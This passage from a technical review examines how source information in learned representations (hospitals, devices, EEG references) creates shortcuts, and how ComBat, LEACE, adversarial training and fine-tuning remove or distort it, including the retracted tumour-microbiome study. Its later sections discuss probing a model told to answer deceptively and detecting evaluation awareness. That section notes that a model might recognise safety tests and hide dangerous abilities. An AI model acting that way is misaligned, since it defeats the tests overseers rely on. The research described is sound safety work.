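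If every trial from a person gave the same score, the 15,312 trials would contain only four independent values, and the correct interval would be about √(15,312 / 4) = 62 times as wide as the one computed from trials. The scores did vary within each person, so the error was smaller, but it still changed the conclusions. Intervals computed from trials separated 27 of the 28 pairs of encoders, while those computed from people separated nine. Even the wider intervals are rough, because four people are too few to estimate reliably how much people differ. On ECG data with 1,487 recordings from 1,324 patients, the two intervals differed in width by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5.

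#### Decodability and performance on new sources

Researchers often judge the risk of a shortcut from decodability or from **transfer**, the performance of a head on a source that it was not trained on. Mussabayeva and colleagues found that these two measures were negatively related on the brain data and positively related on ECGs from different sites. The table shows some of the encoders:

| Encoder | Brain data: LPI | Brain data: transfer AUROC | ECG: LPI | ECG: transfer AUROC |
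|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the task | 0.485 | 0.816 | 0.034 | 0.894 |
| Trained to fill in hidden parts of the signal | 0.917 | 0.628 | 0.007 | 0.706 |
| CBraMod | 0.966 | 0.547 | – | – |
| ECGFounder | – | – | 0.284 | 0.859 |
| MERL | – | – | 0.342 | 0.874 |

The encoders with the most source information transferred worst on the brain data, but on the ECGs the encoder with the least source information did. That encoder's AUROC was only 0.720 on the sources it was trained on and fell only slightly, to 0.706, on new ones, so its problem was capturing little about the diagnosis rather than failing to transfer.

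The change of sign is weaker evidence than it appears, because the positive correlation for the ECG encoders depends entirely on one poor encoder. Calculated from the published values, the correlation between LPI and transfer is about −0.56 for the eight brain encoders and only 0.15 for the seven ECG encoders. Without the poor encoder, the ECG correlation is −0.86.

Other results show that a model that encodes the source less does not always perform better on new sources. In a test on sleep recordings, LaBraM encoded the electrode reference least of three encoders, but BIOT transferred better to new references. Pritha and colleagues tried three changes to their liver network that lowered the AUROC for decoding the scanner from 0.935 to between 0.857 and 0.928, but none improved the network's performance on a new scanner.

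### Stress: changing only the association

To test reliance, the auditor gives some held-out recordings more weight than others, so that the source and diagnosis are associated in a different way. Each recording's weight is

weight = *π*(*y*, *u*) / *p*(*y*, *u*)

where *p*(*y*, *u*) is the share of test recordings with that diagnosis and source, and *π*(*y*, *u*) is the share the auditor wants.

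Suppose a test set has 25 ECGs in each of the four combinations of device and diagnosis, so each has a share of 25%. In the **aligned** condition, device 1 mostly goes with a normal diagnosis, as it did in the exposed head's training data. In the **reversed** condition, it mostly goes with an abnormal one:

| | Recordings | Aligned share | Aligned weight | Reversed share | Reversed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
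| Device 1, normal | 25 | 40% | 1.6 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Device 1, abnormal | 25 | 10% | 0.4 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Device 2, normal | 25 | 10% | 0.4 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Device 2, abnormal | 25 | 40% | 1.6 | 10% | 0.4 |

In both conditions, each device has half the total weight, and so does each diagnosis. The recordings, representations and heads are also the same, so only the association between device and diagnosis differs.

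A head that uses only the device might score every recording from device 2 as more abnormal than every recording from device 1. Its weighted AUROC is 0.8 in the aligned condition, where 80% of the abnormal weight is on device 2 and 80% of the normal weight is on device 1, and 0.2 in the reversed condition. A head that uses the heartbeat and scores it the same way on both devices has the same AUROC in both conditions.

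Let *D* be the AUROC in the aligned condition minus the AUROC in the reversed condition. The **excess vulnerability** is

*G* = *D*(exposed head) − *D*(control head)

If the device-only head is the exposed head and the heartbeat head is the control, *G* = (0.8 − 0.2) − 0 = 0.6.

Real control heads are rarely so stable. When Mussabayeva and colleagues reversed the association for ECGFounder, the exposed head's AUROC fell by 0.065, from 0.943 to 0.878. The control head's AUROC also fell, from 0.936 to 0.895. The two devices recorded different kinds of patients, so features that help with diagnosis can also differ between devices. Without a control head, an auditor would have attributed the whole 0.065 to the association. Subtracting the control head's drop leaves a *G* of about 0.023.

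The method needs test recordings in every combination of source and diagnosis. An empty combination has no recordings to reweight, so the test can't run on source-nested labels. Rare combinations make the result less precise, because a few recordings get large weights. Each fold of the ECG test data had about 1,780 recordings, but in the worst case the reversed condition was only as informative as 756 equally weighted ones.

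### Intervene: removing part of the source information

If *G* shows reliance, the auditor looks for directions in the representation that carry the source and removes them. The procedure first **whitens** the representations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. It then subtracts the part along the source directions and reverses the rescaling. For example, if a whitened representation is (3, 4) and the source direction is the first coordinate, subtraction leaves (0, 4). Both task heads stay the same, so any change in their predictions comes from removing that part.

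The auditor's method for finding the directions depends on the data. In the EEG experiment, the researchers compared each recording under the three electrode references and averaged the differences over the training set. The patient and diagnosis were the same in each version, so the differences could come only from the reference. The three averages sum to zero and therefore span at most two directions, so the researchers removed two.

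Each ECG was recorded on only one device. A direction that separates the devices could also separate healthy from ill patients, because one device had many more normal recordings. The researchers subtracted the average representation for each diagnosis before fitting a probe for the device, then removed the one direction that this probe used. Subtracting the averages reduces the direction's overlap with the diagnosis but can't guarantee that none remains.

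### Verify: checking that the removal is specific and safe

Mussabayeva and colleagues accept a removal only if it passes two checks. First, it must reduce *G* more than removing any of ten random subspaces with the same number of dimensions for each EEG encoder, or any of 100 for each ECG encoder. Second, it must preserve ordinary performance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in AUROC must exclude any loss greater than 0.02 for the EEGs or 0.01 for the ECGs. They set these limits before the evaluation.

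The random comparison is much easier to pass here than in the BERT experiment. One of the EEG encoders had 96 usable dimensions, so removing two random directions took out only about 2% of the variation and left *G* almost unchanged, at 0.221 to 0.231 compared with 0.228. Doing better than random directions shows that the choice of directions matters, but the chosen directions could still contain more than source information, so the limit on lost performance matters more.

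An audit can therefore end in three ways: no reliance, reliance with an accepted removal, or reliance with a rejected removal.

### Results of the five audits

| Audit | *G* before removal | *G* after removal | Change in ordinary AUROC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, trained only on the task | 0.197 | −0.001 | 0.000 | Reliance, removal accepted |
| EEG, also trained to reconstruct the signal | 0.225 | 0.001 | +0.001 | Reliance, removal accepted |
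| ECGFounder | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Reliance, removal accepted |
| ECGFounder, weakly associated devices | 0.00007 | – | – | No reliance |
| CLEF-Small | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Reliance, removal rejected |

#### A known shortcut in EEGs

The EEG audits test the method itself, because the researchers built the shortcut into the data. They trained five encoders with each of the two objectives and tested them on 185 held-out recordings.

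One normal recording shows what the shortcut did. The average reference was the one associated with abnormal recordings in this case, and the table gives the probability of an abnormal diagnosis:

| Reference | Exposed head | Control head | Exposed head after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all electrodes | 0.759 | 0.356 | 0.423 |
| Electrode at the top of the head | 0.140 | 0.335 | 0.342 |
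| Linked ears | 0.185 | 0.316 | 0.316 |

The exposed head classified the same brain activity as abnormal under one reference and normal under the other two. Among the encoders that also learned to reconstruct the signal, switching the reference changed the exposed head's diagnosis for 44.5% of recordings and the control head's for 13.8%.

Removing two directions brought *G* close to zero for all ten encoders. For the reconstruction encoders, a new probe's accuracy at identifying the reference fell from 92% to 36% (chance is 33%). Performance on the same reference and on new references changed by less than 0.002.

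The usual transfer test would have missed this shortcut. It trains each head on recordings with a single reference, so the head can't learn to associate reference with diagnosis. The head can score well even though another head, trained on the same representations with mixed references, would learn the shortcut.

#### Two ECG encoders and the same devices

The main ECG audits used 8,888 recordings from 7,237 patients and two devices, with an association already present in the data. ECGFounder's *G* of 0.023 was small but consistent, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.026. Removing one direction eliminated 91% of *G*. The exposed head then no longer benefited from the shortcut when the association held, with an AUROC of 0.911 in the aligned condition and 0.913 in the reversed one.

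The device could still be decoded after the removal, though the AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.589. The goal was to remove the part that affected the head's decisions, and the rest could include useful information about the patients.

CLEF-Small, an encoder that uses only one of the ECG's 12 leads, had a *G* of 0.060, more than twice the other encoder's. Yet the device was harder to decode from CLEF-Small's representations, with an AUROC of 0.897. An auditor who ranked the two encoders by decodability would have judged the wrong one riskier. This comparison is better evidence than the transfer correlations because the audit tested both encoders on the same recordings, devices and association, and measured reliance directly.

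Removing one direction from CLEF-Small reduced *G* by 63%, more than removing any of the 100 random directions did. But when device and diagnosis were independent, the control head's AUROC fell by 0.039, nearly four times the allowed loss. The exposed head also began to perform better in the reversed condition (0.847) than in the aligned one (0.805). The removed direction evidently carried information about the diagnosis as well as the device, so the researchers rejected the removal.

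#### Devices with almost no association

The researchers also tested ECGFounder on the pair of devices with almost no link to the diagnosis, using the same strong reweighting as in the main audit. *G* was almost exactly zero, which shows that reweighting alone doesn't create apparent reliance.

However, the result was almost inevitable because, when device and diagnosis are almost independent, the exposed and control heads train on nearly the same weighted data and become nearly the same classifier. The finding is a useful check on the procedure, but it doesn't show that ECGFounder's predictions would remain unaffected by these devices if they became associated with the diagnosis.

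### Limits of the audit

The ECG results reflect everything associated with a device, not just its hardware. The classifier given only age, sex and recording year had a *G* of 0.061, about as vulnerable as CLEF-Small.

Mussabayeva and colleagues tried to narrow this down by using only recordings from 1990 to 1999, when both devices were in use. ECGFounder's *G* fell to 0.014, which was 0.004 above the *G* of the classifier given age, sex and year. CLEF-Small's fell only to 0.050, which was 0.040 above the classifier's. CLEF-Small therefore seems to use something about the device or its setting that age, sex and year don't capture, while the evidence that ECGFounder does so is much weaker. Neither result isolates the effect of the hardware, because patients and workflow could still differ in other ways.

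The main finding might not hold with better labels. Among the 3,147 ECGs that a human had validated, ECGFounder's *G* was 0.002, below the 0.01 that the researchers had set as the smallest meaningful effect. This estimate is less reliable because one combination of device and diagnosis had only seven recordings in a test fold, compared with at least 83 in the main audit.

The probes, task heads and removals are all linear. A source signal that appears only in how two coordinates vary together could remain after the removal and still influence a more complex classifier. Removing a single direction can also fail when source and diagnosis overlap, as it did for CLEF-Small. Removing several directions might separate them better, but the researchers did not test this on the ECGs.

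### When there is no separate task head

PhysioTRACE compares two small heads on a fixed encoder. A language model's answer depends on many further layers, and researchers usually have no control version that learned the same task without the association. They can instead change the model's activations and observe its answers, as Elazar and colleagues did.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this approach to a probe for whether a statement is true. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features appeared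 in the top 100 of both rankings.

Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the 16 shared ones, even though it changed fewer answers. Removing 54 shared features changed up to 27% of answers.

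The researchers had chosen the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so a larger effect is unsurprising. The gap was also smaller (12.2% compared with 8.5%) when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Still, the result suggests that a probe's most important features are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

The direction of the changes also matters. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, without making the answers more accurate. The features affected the model's answers, but removing them mostly made it less likely to answer "True", whether or not the statement was true.

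## Removing source information and what is lost with it

When an audit shows that a model relies on the source, the best remedy is new data in which source and label don't vary together. Researchers often can't get such data, so they try to remove the source information instead. They can adjust the representations statistically, delete the directions that carry this information, train a small network to hide it, or retrain the encoder. None of these methods can work when source and label coincide completely, unless other data show the effect of the source alone.

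### ComBat

Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published ComBat in 2007 for gene-expression studies with small batches. It estimates the shifts and spreads in the location-and-scale model. In a small batch, one odd sample can distort the estimated shift for a gene, so ComBat pulls each estimate towards the batch's average shift across all genes. Statisticians call this approach **empirical Bayes**, because the starting expectation comes from the data. For representations, coordinates take the place of genes:

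1. For each coordinate *k*, estimate the baseline *α*[*k*], the construct's effect *β*[*k*] and the remaining spread *σ*[*k*]. Then standardise: *z*[*k*] = (*h*[*k*] − *α*[*k*] − *β*[*k*]·*y*) / *σ*[*k*].
2. For each source, compute the average *g* and variance *d*² of *z*[*k*] over its *n* inputs. The average is the raw estimate of the source's shift.
3. Compute the average *m* and variance *t*² of that source's raw shifts across all coordinates.
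4. Shrink each raw shift towards *m*: *g*\* = (*n*·*t*²·*g* + *d*²·*m*) / (*n*·*t*² + *d*²). Shrink the variances in a similar way, and repeat both calculations until they settle.
5. Remove the shrunken shift and spread, then restore the rest: *h*\*[*k*] = *α*[*k*] + *β*[*k*]·*y* + *σ*[*k*]·(*z*[*k*] − *g*\*) / *d*\*.

Suppose a hospital's raw shift in one coordinate is 2, its average shift across coordinates is 0.5, *t*² is 0.25 and *d*² is 1. With five inputs, ComBat estimates a shift of (2.5 + 0.5)/2.25 = 1.33. With 100 inputs it estimates 1.94, because the estimate depends less on the other coordinates when the sample is larger.

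The term *β*[*k*]·*y* protects the construct's effect, but it requires the label of every input, and a new patient's label is unknown. If an analyst leaves the term out, ComBat treats a difference in disease rates between hospitals as part of the hospital effect. ComBat also needs a batch of inputs from a new hospital before it can correct any of them.

### ComBat on tumour images and brain scans

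Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, applied ComBat to three networks' representations of patches from colon and stomach tumours, and trained classifiers on them before and after correction. For one network on the colon data, the AUROC for predicting which site supplied the tissue fell from 0.960 to 0.506. The AUROC for predicting microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, barely changed (from 0.667 to 0.669), though this signal was already weak before correction.

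Race and response to treatment became harder to predict after ComBat. Both were associated with the site, so the original classifiers may have predicted them by recognising the site. But ComBat may also have removed real differences between the patients, and the scores can't show which happened.

The same ambiguity appears in brain imaging. Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, corrected representations from BrainLM and SwiFT, two networks pretrained on scans of brain activity. One of their datasets, ADHD-200, has 760 young people from nine sites. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers for the site and for a diagnosis of ADHD:

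| Network | Classifier | Site, before | Site, after | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM | Linear | 94.3% | 28.5% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| BrainLM | Nonlinear | 89.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| SwiFT | Linear | 89.5% | 25.4% | 71.1% | 61.0% |
| SwiFT | Nonlinear | 85.1% | 52.2% | 68.4% | 65.8% |

After correction, the linear classifiers did no better than always guessing the largest site, which would be right for about 28% of these people. The nonlinear classifiers still named the right site more than half the time. ComBat doesn't correct differences between sites in how coordinates vary together, and a nonlinear classifier can use those differences.

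Tao and colleagues describe diagnosis accuracy as essentially unaffected, which is fair for BrainLM but not for the linear classifier on SwiFT. That classifier's accuracy fell by ten points, to below the 64% that always answering "no ADHD" would give.

Some of the lost accuracy may never have come from signs of ADHD. Two sites supplied no patients with ADHD. Based on the published counts, choosing the more common diagnosis at each site would be right for 67% of people, about the same accuracy as BrainLM.

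ComBat also removed most of what the representations revealed about brain activity. A linear model on SwiFT's representations explained 19.7% of the variation in how strongly brain regions fluctuate together before correction, and 0.9% afterwards. Tao and colleagues attribute the high scores before correction mainly to scanner and site signatures. However, average age ranged from 8.8 years at one site to 16.8 at another, so correcting for site would also remove differences due to age.

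In pathology, stain normalisation can also leave a lot of source information in the data. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) tested one version, Reinhard normalisation, on lymph-node tissue. When tissue class and institution were as strongly associated as possible, classifiers on several models still had AUROCs near zero, so the institution must have remained recognisable. In their PathoROB study, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues combined stain normalisation with batch correction of the representations, which reduced but did not eliminate errors in later tasks.

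### Erasing directions

The original BERT experiments removed properties by repeatedly training a linear classifier and deleting the directions it used. This method is **iterative nullspace projection** (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. With two sources, the classifier's weights form a single direction *w*, and each round replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − *w*(*w*·*h*)/(*w*·*w*)

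This removes one dimension, including anything else it carries.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found a more economical method in *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every source has the same average representation. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. For two sources whose averages differ by *d*, the formula is

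*h*′ = *h* − *d* · [*d*·Σ⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)] / [*d*·Σ⁻¹*d*]

where *μ* is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary and vary together. The fraction measures how far an input lies towards one source, giving less weight to noisy coordinates. LEACE then moves the input back along *d* by that amount.

For example, two equally large hospitals might have average representations (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Within each hospital, the two coordinates vary independently, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 4. The formula subtracts (4*h*₁ + *h*₂)/5 from both coordinates. Both hospital averages become (0, 0), and an input at (2, −3) moves to (1, −4). The first coordinate has four times the weight in the subtracted amount because its variance within each hospital is a quarter as large.

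Making the averages equal can remove information about the label when source and label overlap. If every diseased case comes from one hospital, equal hospital averages mean equal averages for healthy and diseased cases, so no linear classifier can detect the disease afterwards. Researchers can avoid this by fitting LEACE to a sample with the same disease rate at each hospital. Even then, if disease and hospital affect the representation in similar directions, removing hospital information will damage disease information. PhysioTRACE rejected its correction of CLEF-Small because of this kind of damage.

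### Training against a source classifier

**Adversarial training** sets two objectives against each other. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, left each pathology encoder unchanged and added a small network, the adaptor, that transforms its representations. Training repeats these steps:

1. The adaptor transforms a batch of representations. One classifier predicts the disease from the result, and another predicts the hospital.
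2. Both classifiers adjust their weights to reduce their own errors.
3. The adaptor adjusts its weights to reduce the disease classifier's errors and *increase* the hospital classifier's errors.

A **gradient reversal layer** makes the third step possible. The gradient specifies how to change each weight to reduce an error, and this layer flips the gradient's sign between the hospital classifier and the adaptor. A parameter *λ*, which Zhang set to 0.5, controls the importance of hiding the hospital relative to predicting the disease.

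Zhang tested 11 models on 4,029 patches from four hospitals, covering two types of breast cancer. To limit demographic differences, all the patients were white women aged 60 to 79. AUROCs for predicting the hospital fell from 0.82–0.99 to 0.49–0.76. No model's AUROC for predicting the disease fell by more than 0.02.

These patches were unusually easy to classify, since Zhang kept only those that another model, CONCH, had classified correctly with over 80% confidence. The results therefore give little evidence of how much is lost on difficult cases. The test sets also came from the same four hospitals as the training data, so they can't show whether the adaptor helps at a new hospital.

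Zhang doesn't say whether the final hospital scores came from a newly trained classifier. This matters because an adaptor can learn to encode the hospital in a way that the classifier it trained against can't detect. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg found that new classifiers could recover demographic information from text representations even when the adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance.

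### Fine-tuning the encoder

Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself by continuing its training. One approach uses the same piece of tissue scanned on several machines. The encoder processes two scans, *a* and *b*, and training reduces a contrastive loss such as

loss = −log [exp(*s*(*a*, *b*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*s*(*a*, *c*)/*τ*)]

Here *s* is the similarity of two representations, *c* runs over *b* and scans of other tissue, and *τ* controls how strongly the closest matches count. The loss is small when the two scans of the same tissue have similar representations and scans of other tissue have less similar ones. Each update adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the loss.

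*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends using such matched scans to improve pathology models after their initial training. Matched scans hold the patient constant, so fine-tuning on them does not train the model to remove differences between hospitals' patients. It could still train the model to discard fine detail that only the sharper scanner captures.

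In July 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reported results for ten models. The researchers work at Waiv, a company that released two of the improved models. The table gives averages across all ten:

| Measure | Before | After | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathoROB robustness index | 0.72 | 0.87 | 10 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured gene activity | 0.398 | 0.411 | 9 |
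| Score on 63 tasks with whole slides | 54.9 | 56.6 | 10 |

The paper also reports a 43% gain in overall performance, but this figure comes from the models' rankings, and the underlying scores rose only slightly. Even a small gain is notable, because removing source information could easily have made the models worse.

The best evidence that the change carries over to new hospitals comes from five Dutch centres that supplied no data for the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced how closely groups of similar patches in Phikon-v2's representations matched the centre, from 0.46 to 0.01, and increased how closely they matched the presence of tumour, from 0.00 to 0.67 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An older model, Phikon, improved much less. Its robustness index for these centres rose from 0.011 to 0.244, so its representations still reflected the hospital more than the tissue.

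The researchers acknowledge that the robustness index doesn't directly measure how well a model performs on a specific task when the data change. It also doesn't show whether a classifier trained on confounded data would stop relying on the source.

### How correction can create a signal

A correction that protects the difference between healthy and diseased cases can create a difference that wasn't there. Suppose a coordinate responds to neither disease nor source. Of 12 readings, ten are 0 and two differ by chance:

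| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1 |
| Diseased | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Within each source, diseased cases average 1 more than healthy ones. The correction therefore estimates a disease effect of 1 and a shift of −1 for source 2. It removes the shift by adding 1 to every reading from source 2. All six healthy cases now read 0 and all six diseased cases read 1, so two chance readings have produced a perfect separation. ComBat's shrinkage would weaken this separation but might not eliminate it.

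Nygaard and colleagues showed the problem by replacing real gene data with random numbers. They kept the original unbalanced design, ran ComBat with the groups protected, then tested for differences and found far too many small *p*-values. The size of the error depends on how unbalanced the design is, so larger samples don't fix it.

The 12 readings have an effective sample size of 1.67, but a standard test on the corrected data assumes 3. This inflates the *F*-statistic, the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them, by a factor of 1.8. In a large study with the same proportions, the false positive rate would be about 14% instead of the intended 5%.

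The error can be substantial even in a less extreme design. Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a 30-sample, three-batch experiment from the original ComBat paper. Correcting the data before the statistical test gave 1,003 significant results, while including the batch in the test gave 377. They recommend the second approach.

In machine learning, a correction that uses the labels of test cases can also encode those labels in the features. A classifier will then appear to predict labels that the correction has already supplied.

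### The cancer microbiome study

This kind of leak appears to have affected a prominent study of microbes in tumours. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection of genetic data, for traces of microbes. They reported distinctive microbial signatures for 32 of 33 types of cancer. Most of their classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate, and some needed only microbial DNA from blood.

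Several centres had sequenced the samples, each handling a different mix of cancers. Data for ten cancer types came from a single centre (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*). Poore and colleagues used a procedure called Voom-SNM to remove differences between centres. Voom converts counts to a logarithmic scale, and SNM then removes batch differences while preserving biological differences that the analyst specifies.

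*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) identified two errors. The first occurred before normalisation, when the original analysis counted human DNA as microbial. Its reference database left out the human genome but included draft bacterial genomes contaminated with human sequences. For bladder cancer, the original study reported an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* DNA per sample, whereas the reanalysis found 36.

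The second error was in the normalisation. One of the most useful features for identifying adrenal cancer was *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus. In the raw data, only one of the 17,625 samples contained any trace of it. Yet normalisation gave 71 of the 79 adrenal cancer samples the same value, about 3.079. Only 77 other samples had a value that low, so a classifier could find most adrenal cancers with a single threshold.

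Gihawi and colleagues then tested whether normalisation alone could produce accurate classifiers. They selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 groups of microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data could not distinguish one cancer from another. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original study's code. The typical classifier correctly identified 94% of the tumours of its cancer type and correctly ruled out 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the new classifier did at least as well as the original.

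This is very strong evidence that the procedure created a signal, though Gihawi and colleagues couldn't determine exactly how. They suspected that the supervised step had leaked the cancer type. Zhu and colleagues point to the uneven distribution of cancers across centres. If a centre handled only a few cancer types, any adjustment specific to that centre would also mark those types.

The original team defended its conclusions in *Oncogene* in February 2024. *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* reported that raw and corrected data predicted cancer type equally well within each batch, and that the signatures remained after more thorough removal of human DNA. Good predictions from raw data would be evidence for a real signal, but they wouldn't validate the published classifiers, which used the normalised data.

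*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of them, published in 2022, after they failed to reproduce its results with an updated method (*Retraction Note*).

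The retraction doesn't rule out microbes in tumours. Zhu and colleagues note that human papillomavirus still appears in cervical cancer samples under stricter methods.

### How removal can destroy a signal

Removing information about the source can also remove useful information that varies with it. In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied microscope images that show where proteins are located in human cells. Laboratories prepare these images in batches on plates. Images from one plate share lighting and preparation, so biologists usually treat the plate as a nuisance.

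In this collection, the plate also carries information about what is in the image. Nearly every plate holds a single cell line, and a typical plate uses about 25 of the collection's 14,678 antibodies, which mark particular proteins. Knowing the plate removes 99.9% of the uncertainty about the cell line and 65.2% about the antibody. These percentages come from the same entropy calculation that Schuler and Schuler used for studies and genes.

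Gardès and colleagues used gradient reversal to make an encoder suppress information about which plate an image came from. The score for locating proteins fell by 0.51 points compared with training that ignored the plate. Rewarding the encoder for encoding the plate raised the score by 0.31. They attribute the drop to lost information about the cell line and the antibody. A protein's location is hard to determine without the shape of the surrounding cell, and the antibody determines which protein the image shows.

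The entropy figures make this explanation plausible, but the drop in score is weak evidence for it. The drop is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.7 points across ten low-resolution runs of the researchers' full method. The researchers also don't report a probe showing that cell-line and antibody information had disappeared.

Rewarding the encoder for useful information worked better. When Gardès and colleagues trained it to group images by antibody, the score rose from 53.0 to 54.7 at low resolution. The cell line also became less prominent, although nothing in the training suppressed it directly. Predictions of the cell line from neighbouring images were 75% accurate, compared with 87% when the encoder was trained without antibody grouping. They advise against suppressing a factor such as the plate unless the training also rewards the useful information tied to it.

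### When removal is justified

Removing source information is easiest to justify when the same sample has been measured by several sources, as with tissue scanned on several machines. Without matched samples, each label should at least occur in several sources.

A table of dependencies like the one for plates takes minutes to compute and can reveal a problem before any training. Researchers also need to decide whether the information tied to the source is a nuisance, which depends on their purpose. Age might be a nuisance in a test for ADHD but essential in a study of brain development.

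Researchers should also have evidence that the model relies on the source before removing information about it, since removal risks damage and offers little benefit if the model ignores the source. They should fit the correction to training data only, then compare performance within each source before and after the correction. A fall in the pooled score could reflect the loss of a shortcut, but a clear fall within a source means the correction damaged information about the construct. This comparison would help explain SwiFT's ten-point drop.

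After removing source information, researchers often train a probe to predict the source and treat a chance-level score as proof that the removal worked. This isn't enough, because in the brain scans nonlinear classifiers could still identify the site after linear ones had failed. LEACE guarantees that linear probes will fail on the data used to fit it, but not that nonlinear ones will. Even a flexible probe can miss remaining source information if it has too few examples or is poorly trained.

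Training several new probes of different kinds is a better check for remaining source information, especially if their scores stay at chance as the training data grow. Researchers should also repeat the reliance test, which reverses the association between source and label. If the reversal no longer changes a classifier's predictions, any remaining source information has little effect on that classifier, though a new classifier trained on the same representations could still learn to use it.

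## Do evaluation-awareness probes detect the test or its format?

Developers run safety tests to decide whether an AI model is fit for release. A test supports that decision only if the model behaves as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability or refuse requests it would normally help with. It might also behave worse than usual because it infers that its actions have no real consequences. Researchers want to know whether models can tell tests from real use, and whether a probe can detect when they do from their activations.

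### Asking a model about a transcript

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

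Needham and colleagues asked each model five questions, chosen from 28 based on their cost and how well they worked on GPT-4.1. If four of the five answers are "test", the transcript scores 0.8. Asking about testing may make a model suspect a test. If this raised every score equally, the ranking of transcripts and the AUROC would stay the same, but it might raise some scores more than others.

*Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from the same project, looked for the cues behind the models' answers. In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, while typos suggested a real user. A formal system prompt made agent transcripts seem real but made chats seem like tests. The researchers traced this contradiction to how they had built their data. They had generated the "real" agent transcripts with a coding tool called Aider, and formal system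 prompts happened to identify those transcripts.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem in newer data. They had six models judge real coding sessions in which one of the six had been the assistant. The assistant's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Their correction for this is similar to ComBat. They standardised the scores within each model family and type of interaction, rescaled them to match the judge's own family, and moved each original score a tenth of the way towards its rescaled value. Before this correction, AUROCs for 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

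### The contrast direction

Reading a model's activations avoids having to ask it anything. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tried this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. Their probe was a **contrast direction**, the difference between mean activations on two sets of prompts, scaled to length 1:

*v* = (*m*[test] − *m*[deployment]) / ‖*m*[test] − *m*[deployment]‖

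Here *m* is a mean activation at one layer, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. To score a new prompt of *T* tokens (words or parts of words), they averaged over the tokens' activations:

score = (1/*T*) Σ *v*·*h*[*t*]

For example, if the two means are (3, 1) and (0, −3), their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt whose activations average (2, 1) scores 2.0. A prompt counts as a test if its score is above a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues set this threshold using prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which has examples of both tests and real use.

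They built the direction they relied on most from 203 questions, such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated. Each question appeared once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and they took the difference in activations at the answer. The question was the same both times, so its format cancelled out. However, "yes" meant "test" in the examples they give, so the direction could partly encode agreement rather than the idea of being tested.

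This direction reached an AUROC of 0.816 on the SAD prompts, and the best directions from six training sets ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. By comparison, prompt length scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the direction captured meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than a spurious correlation.

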